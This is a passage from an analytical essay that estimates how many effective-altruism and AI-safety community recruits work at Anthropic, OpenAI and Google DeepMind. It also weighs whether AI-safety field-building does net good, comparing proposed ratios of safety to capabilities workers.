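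A longer discussion began in December 2025, when Jeff Kaufman, who directs a biosecurity project, argued that donors should give sooner because Anthropic's staff might soon bring billions to the causes he supported. One commenter, who said they had done no research, assumed that employees owned at most $50 billion of the company and effective altruists at most $20 billion of that. If three quarters of these effective altruists kept their word and gave away half, charities would receive $7.5 billion.

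The commenter in effect assumed that effective altruists held up to 40% of the staff's shares. Another participant thought the numbers were far too high and expected between $250 million and $1 billion in total. They pointed out that almost nobody gives away half their wealth, and recalled that the typical effective altruist who was earning to give donated only about 5% of their income. They also guessed that senior people, who hold most of the shares, were more selfish than average.

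Others disagreed. One noted that employees had been able to pledge shares on joining and have them matched three to one, which gave them a strong reason to commit early. Another expected senior staff to be more generous because early employees were more likely than recent hires to have ties to effective altruism, a pattern that also appears in the dilution table. Students, who have little to give, may also have lowered the 5%.

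Only one person in these discussions seems to have estimated a headcount, and they expected Anthropic to produce 50 to 100 donors with tens or hundreds of millions of dollars each. That would be 1% to 2% of today's staff, but the estimate covers only the very rich, so it leaves out recruits who joined too late to make that much money.

By mid-2026 the estimates had become more detailed. In the discussion under *Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder*, the guesses were as follows:

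| Group | Share of the company | Part of that group's shares that will go to good AI safety work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 10% | 17% | 1.7% |
| Staff | 24% | 14% | 3.4% |
| Investors | 66% | 3.5% | 2.3% |

The total is a little over 7% of the company, which the person who made these guesses rounded down to 7%. They called the guesses quick and told readers not to defer to them. They thought staff had pledged 65% of their shares, so they expected only about a fifth of the pledged stock to be donated well. A critic in the same discussion was more pessimistic and predicted that most of the money would pay for inoffensive research that AI companies were already doing. The two disagreed about which donations do any good, so neither side's figure can serve as a count of effective altruists, since an employee who gives everything to malaria charities would add nothing to the 14%.

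Even a perfect estimate of the money would be a poor guide to the number of people, because early employees own much more stock. TechCrunch expected the $23 billion in pledges to attract about $53 billion in matching shares, or $2.30 for each dollar pledged. Since the match was three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff, about 65% of the pledged stock must have come from the longer-serving group.

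Suppose each of the 300 early employees holds ten times as many shares as each of the 5,000 later ones. If half of the early employees and 5% of the later ones are recruits, recruits make up 8% of employees but own 22% of the staff's shares. Treating the 22% as a share of headcount would overestimate the number of recruits almost threefold.

The largest totals are even less useful for counting staff. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that leading American AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy, but this covers several companies and every cause. Anthropic's founders promised to give away 80% of their shares, and the promised shares were worth $112 billion at the initial share price, but they belong to only seven people. In its S-1, Anthropic describes the promise as "voluntary, revocable" and not legally binding. Benjamin Soskis, a historian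 of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have managed to give away their fortunes.

### Safety and other roles at Anthropic

In a rough count, McAleese found 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic in September 2025, when the company probably had 1,800 to 2,000 employees. Assuming the safety staff grew as fast as the rest of the company, there were about 110 a year later. At least 15 recruits would then work outside technical safety at the low end of the working range (125 recruits), and at least 615 at the high end (725 recruits).

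This changes a great deal if safety also includes security, policy and trust-and-safety staff. If safety posts then make up 11% of the company, the same share as in the invented lab of 3,000, there are about 580 of them. At the high end of the estimate, at least 145 recruits must work outside safety. At the low end, or with the proven minimum of 25 recruits, all of them could hold safety posts. Individual cases, such as the MATS alumnus on the pretraining team, still show that at least some recruits work outside safety.

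Dividing the remaining recruits between capabilities and other roles would take a breakdown of Anthropic's staff by job, which the company doesn't appear to publish. Using the MATS ratio of 8 safety jobs to 1 in capabilities would be a mistake, because even if recruits held all 110 safety posts, it would put only about 14 of them in capabilities roles. At the high end of the range, that would leave about 600 in sales, law and similar jobs, which is hard to believe of communities with so many programmers.

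### OpenAI

The February conference list gives no lower bound for OpenAI because the published figure combines four companies, and insiders' statements give no upper bound. The list can still be used to compare OpenAI with Anthropic, since Anthropic's registration rate was at least three times OpenAI's.

Under the assumptions behind Anthropic's working range, recruits made up about 4% to 18% of its staff in February 2026, a higher share than in September because hiring had diluted its early employees less. Assuming recruits at the two labs were equally likely to register, OpenAI's share was at most a third of Anthropic's, which is 1.3% on the lowest assumptions and 6% on the highest. OpenAI had 4,500 employees in March, so these limits correspond to 60 and 270 recruits.

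A total of 270 fits easily with OpenAI's history. It could consist of a fifth of the 770 people who worked there in late 2023 and 3% of everyone hired since. One forum user thought that effective altruists were less common among OpenAI's senior managers than among Anthropic's, especially after Anthropic's founders left OpenAI.

The weak point is the assumption that effective altruists at OpenAI and Anthropic were equally likely to register for the conference. After the attempt to remove Altman in 2023, those at OpenAI had more reason to avoid an event named after the movement. If they were half as likely to register, the maximum for OpenAI doubles to 540 people, or 12% of its staff. An accurate count of OpenAI's safety staff wouldn't help divide its recruits by role until someone finds a lower bound on the number of recruits.

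### Google DeepMind

The data give no usable range for Google DeepMind. It has no official headcount, the San Francisco list is a poor guide to its staff, and no insider seems to have said publicly, even vaguely, how many colleagues belong to these communities. The number is above zero, since it includes named people such as Nanda.

Another lab's percentage would not give a reliable estimate for Google DeepMind. Since the merger with Google Brain, its staff do not trace back to a small founding group as Anthropic's do. Applying OpenAI's 6% would require a headcount for Google DeepMind and would assume that the two labs hired from the same places. A registration list from a London conference and a reliable staff total would be enough to start an estimate.

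| Lab and date | Lower bound | Working range | Upper limit | Input that moves the result most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2026 | about 25 (0.5%) | 125 to 725 (2% to 14%) | about 2,650 (50%) | share of recruits among staff hired since 2023 |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | none from lists | up to 270 (6%) | none | how likely its recruits were to register for the conference, compared with Anthropic's |
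| Google DeepMind | a few named people | none | none | total staff |

### Errors that spoil these estimates

Mixing tests is probably the most common error. For example, a reader who learns that half of Anthropic's staff pledge shares to charity, and that effective altruists pledge money to charity, may conclude that half of the staff, or 2,650 people, are effective altruists.

Mixing dates also gives 2,650, if half of the staff in late 2023 were community recruits and that half is applied to the 5,300 employees of 2026. The two figures do not confirm each other, because the first counts donors and the second includes people Anthropic never hired.

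Lists such as those of pledge signatories, MATS alumni and conference registrants overlap, so adding them together counts some people two or three times.

The opposite error is to treat a lower bound as a total. In the only published count, about 1% of Anthropic's staff attended one effective altruism conference. Someone defending Anthropic against the charge that effective altruists run it could truthfully cite that figure, but it is no evidence that the other 99% have no tie to the movement, since most of them may never have thought of going.

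## What the ratio means for recruiting people into AI safety

Much of the interest in these counts comes from the decision whether to keep recruiting people into AI safety. Field-building is worth doing if the safety workers it adds do more good than the capabilities workers it adds do harm. Asya argues in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that someone who persuades an equally talented friend to spend a career on AI safety nearly doubles their own lifetime contribution, while giving up only a little of their own time.

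The doubling depends on what the friend ends up doing. Asya's list of ways field-building can do harm includes misrepresenting ideas to the public, putting off potential allies and empowering people who make things worse. One reader's main worry was instead that these programmes also feed people into capabilities work and bring advanced AI closer, though the reader did not know how big the effect was.

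The disagreement comes down to one number. Let *k* be the number of extra capabilities workers whose harm one extra safety worker makes up for. A programme does net good if

*k* × safety workers added > capabilities workers added

A headcount can give the numbers of safety and capabilities workers, but *k* is a judgement about what their work is worth. The count should also include only people who took these jobs because of the recruiting, which can change the ratio a great deal. A commenter reported that MATS alumni held 8 safety jobs for every capabilities job. Two cases with invented shares show how much this ratio could change. If the programme made the difference for half of the safety recruits and a tenth of the capabilities recruits, the counterfactual ratio is 40 to 1. If it made the difference for a fifth of the safety recruits and four fifths of the capabilities recruits, the ratio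 is 2 to 1.

### The pool arithmetic

Another commenter answered the worry with hypothetical numbers. If the world has 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS sends 500 people into each group, the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from 10:1 to 7:1. The commenter thought this a large improvement, and considered an even split a far too pessimistic assumption for MATS.

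The figure of 1,000 people working on AI safety is close to the real one. According to *Building the field of AI safety*, a few dozen people worked full-time on the risks of advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand did by 2025. The figure of 10,000 capabilities researchers has no similar source, and a larger one would make the programme look better. With 30,000 capabilities researchers, the same 1,000 recruits would move the ratio from 30:1 to about 20:1.

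The ratio improves whenever a programme's mix is better than the existing pool's. A programme that sent 900 people into capabilities and 100 into safety would improve it from 10:1 to 9.9:1, but few people would fund that programme. Using the pool arithmetic amounts to assuming that *k* is 10.

A better ratio also doesn't have to mean less risk. Nate Soares, an alignment researcher, explains why in *A note about differential technological development*, using a toy model in which aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that many people can work on at once. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people are available. If AGI is 26 years away, anything that brings it forward by two years is fatal, because it leaves too little time to finish the 25-year pieces.

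If 500 recruits join each side in this model, and capabilities research speeds up in proportion to the number of researchers, the 5% increase in capabilities researchers shortens the 26 years to 24.8. The safety researchers would put in about 37,000 person-years instead of 26,000, far more than they need, but they still wouldn't finish the pieces that take 25 years. If AGI were 30 years away, they would have 28.6 years and the recruits would do no damage. Safety research would fail in the first case and succeed in the second, although the ratio is 7:1 in both.

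One reader challenged the model by noting that engineering work can be divided among many people much better than mathematics can, which is why technology advances so fast in wartime. The reply was that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows how to do it even in principle. Another reader thought rough, practical alignment methods might be enough if people could use each generation of well-behaved AI to help align the next. A third wondered whether AGI also depends on a few long tasks that extra staff can't speed up. If it does, 5% more researchers would save much less than 5% of the time.

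Soares was fairly confident that many people who do capabilities work at the labs and justify it as helping alignment do more harm than good. He described them as more often near effective altruism than at its centre, so pledge lists and conference registrations would probably miss a lot of them.

### Proposed break-even ratios

The lowest proposed value comes from the forum discussion in which users defended capabilities jobs as training. The original poster wanted the movement to shun people who hold such jobs. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, disagreed. The poster summarized his reasoning as saying that gaining one safety researcher seems worth tolerating or enabling five capabilities researchers. This summary comes from someone who disagreed with Ngo, and it gives a ratio he would accept, which may not be the highest he would accept, so his break-even point could be higher than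 five.

In 2023, MATS judged in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* that one more typical trainee focused on safety was worth five to ten more typical capabilities researchers. It was responding to critics who said that such programmes encourage talented people who end up furthering capabilities. The commenter who reported the 8 to 1 ratio in 2026 had moved much further, to a break-even of probably about 1:100, though they did not think 1:10 was crazy.

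| Proposal | *k* | What it assumes about one more worker |
|---|---|---|
| Ngo, as an opponent summarised him | at least 5 | tolerating capabilities staff brings in safety researchers who would otherwise stay away |
| MATS, 2023 | 5 to 10 | most capabilities researchers work on things like image generation, and safety has more easy problems left |
| Pool arithmetic, 2026 | 10 | a 1% larger safety field makes up for a 1% larger capabilities field |
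| MATS alumni commenter, 2026 | about 100, possibly 10 | the newcomers on both sides are typical; the comment gives no further reasons |

The growth of the labs might justify raising the ratio from 5 or 10 to 100. *AI safety undervalues founders* notes that an influential 2022 memo warned against growing the safety field too fast, for fear of diluting it, while frontier AI companies doubled or tripled in size every year. One more engineer matters less to a company of 5,000 than to one of 300. But the same applies, more weakly, to one more safety researcher, because the safety field has also grown. For this argument to support a ratio of 100, the capabilities pool would have to be 100 times the size of the safety pool, or there would have to be a reason to think that a 1% larger safety field is worth ten times as much as the pool arithmetic assumes.

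The table's values also assume that newcomers to safety are useful. A commenter under Asya's post, who expected AI to outdo top human experts by 2028, guessed that half of the people entering the field in the next year would never catch up with AI systems in research ability. Others replied that most of the field's influence comes from explaining the situation to people rather than from research, and that many newcomers do useful work within a year. Even if the first commenter is right, halving the number of useful safety workers turns 8 to 1 into 4 to 1, which still passes easily at any *k* in the table.

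A few critics reject the trade altogether. Soares writes that he has heard people defend their work as producing two units of alignment progress for each unit of capabilities progress. He thinks this trade is usually bad, because the alignment work gained is the kind that many people can do at once. His units are amounts of progress, so they can't be converted into numbers of staff. In *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, Ellen argues that safety jobs at the three labs do harm in themselves. She reasons that engineers add complexity to the models faster than anyone can learn to contain it, and that research on dangerous capabilities can give other people ideas for building them. On this view *k* is negative for a lab's safety staff, so at a ratio of 8 to 1 all nine jobs are harmful.

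### Crediting the labs' foundings to field-building

All the proposed ratios cover only ordinary workers. One participant in the 2026 discussion objected that the same communities' efforts to spread concern about AI had also, loosely speaking, led to the foundings of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The participant thought that if these foundings count, field-building has probably done far more harm than good so far, but wasn't sure that they should count.

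Suppose, with invented numbers, that the communities have put 800 people into safety work and 100 into capabilities work. With *k* at 5, the safety workers offset 4,000 capabilities workers, so the net effect is negative if the foundings sped up AI more than 3,900 extra capabilities workers would have. That threshold rises to 7,900 with *k* at 10 and 79,900 with *k* at 100. By the latest dated counts, OpenAI and Anthropic have about 9,800 employees between them, in all kinds of jobs. The two foundings could therefore outweigh every later placement at the low end of the proposed ratios, but almost certainly not at the high end.

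The size of the two companies is a crude measure of their effect. Many of their engineers would have built AI at Google or Meta anyway, which makes the effect smaller. But GPT-3 also led rivals to put more money into language models, which OpenAI's headcount doesn't reflect.

Habryka answered the objection by arguing that anyone who blames the communities for all the harm that followed from them must also credit them with all the good. He counted as benefits their long public record of worrying about AI for altruistic reasons and their position as one of the few places people turn to for ideas about what to do. He thought these might outweigh the harm from the acceleration, but he still found it plausible that the whole effort had done net harm.

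Asya gave similar reasons and was more confident. She doubted that a world without these labs would have gained much useful time to prepare, and expected it to face the same dangers more blindly. She also thought that any future acceleration would be much smaller than in the past, because so many people with no interest in catastrophic risk now invest in AI.

The demand for equal treatment is fair, but it shifts the argument to questions a staff count can't answer, because nobody can express a public track record as a number of workers. Both people who made the demand have a stake in the answer, since Asya's team pays for field-building and Habryka was partly crediting his own website.

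Habryka thinks the bigger problem is that some field-building undoes the good that other field-building does. His short test is that programmes do harm if they mostly send people to places that reward building more powerful AI or gaining personal power, and do good if they put people in positions where the main incentive is to help others understand the situation accurately. He warned that no short description captures his whole judgement.

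This test would sort recruits by employer, whereas the MATS figures sort them by role. A safety researcher at a lab racing to release its next model could therefore count as harmful. By the earlier estimate, about 360 MATS alumni work in safety or security and 45 in capabilities. If 14% of the 360 work at the three labs, the proportion McAleese found for technical safety researchers generally, grouping those 50 or so people with the 45 would cut the ratio from 8 to 1 to about 3 to 1.

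### How much of the AGI work these communities supplied

The older defence of safety researchers who help advance capabilities is that there are too few of them to matter. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session from April 2021, Christiano said that even if he tried full-time to push AI forward, he would be a small part of that effort, whereas he was a much larger part of the work that would suffer if AI moved too fast. Later participants attribute a reply to Beth Barnes, founder of the AI evaluation group METR. If the communities are right about AI, the reply goes, they understand things that most machine-learning researchers get wrong, so each member might push the field forward as much as many ordinary researchers would.

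In a later online argument, one side held that OpenAI and Anthropic account for a huge share of the past decade's progress, and that both have close ties to AI safety researchers. They argued that helping to create a lab should count as capabilities work, and that the safety community therefore did a very significant part of it. The other side accepted much of this about the past, and thought Barnes's reply had aged well. They argued that few researchers took AGI seriously then, so the safety community made up a small part of all capabilities research but a much larger part of the work aimed at AGI. Now that most lab staff take AGI seriously, they said, one more person persuaded by a friend to work on safety should add little to capabilities research.

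The first side replied that many newer believers only follow fashion, while people who think for themselves about advanced AI still set its direction. It argued that Anthropic's staff took ideas such as self-improving AI more seriously than staff at DeepMind or OpenAI did, and that Anthropic caught up with both from far behind. But Anthropic is only one company, and its success could have other causes, including its founders' experience with GPT-3.

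*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* also disputes Christiano's small-share argument. It argues that only a few machine-learning researchers work at the cutting edge and that they felt little commercial pressure before ChatGPT, so ideas that look obvious now might have gone untried for longer.

Neither side gave numbers, but as an illustration, if 5% of capabilities researchers came from these communities and each did five times as much as an average colleague, they would account for 21% of the progress. Counting each capabilities recruit five times would also change a field-building ratio of 8 to 1 into 8 to 5, which still favours field-building at any *k* in the table. Founders are a harder case, because a multiplier of five is far too small for someone who starts a lab.

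### How precise a headcount would need to be

For people who accept one of the ratios in the table, the MATS figure leaves a large margin for error. A programme that places eight people in safety for each one in capabilities does net harm only if *k* is below one eighth. With *k* at 5, the reported ratio would have to be too high by a factor of 40 for the programme to do net harm, and with *k* at 100, by a factor of 800. Missing survey answers and disputed RLHF jobs can't account for an error that large.

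A count of the labs' own staff could matter more. The working range for Anthropic tops out at 725 recruits, and the company had perhaps 110 technical safety posts. If recruits held all of those posts and the other recruits worked on capabilities, there would be 5.6 capabilities recruits for each safety recruit, just past the break-even point for *k* = 5, so field-building would fail. With *k* at 10, it would fail only if recruits held fewer than 66 of the safety posts, and with *k* at 100, only if they held seven or fewer. If there were only 125 recruits, the bottom of the range, field-building could pass at any of these values of *k*.

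A reader who puts *k* between 5 and 10 has reason to want a better count. It would need to show, to within 20 or 30 people, how many recruits hold safety posts at Anthropic. It would also need to separate capabilities jobs from sales and legal ones, which would lower the 5.6, and include safety researchers at nonprofits and universities, who far outnumber those at the three labs in McAleese's count.

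A more precise total would change little for someone persuaded by the argument about foundings. A better use of the same effort would be to trace the few dozen people who started the labs or led their largest training runs, and find out when each first encountered these communities and what they had planned to do before then.
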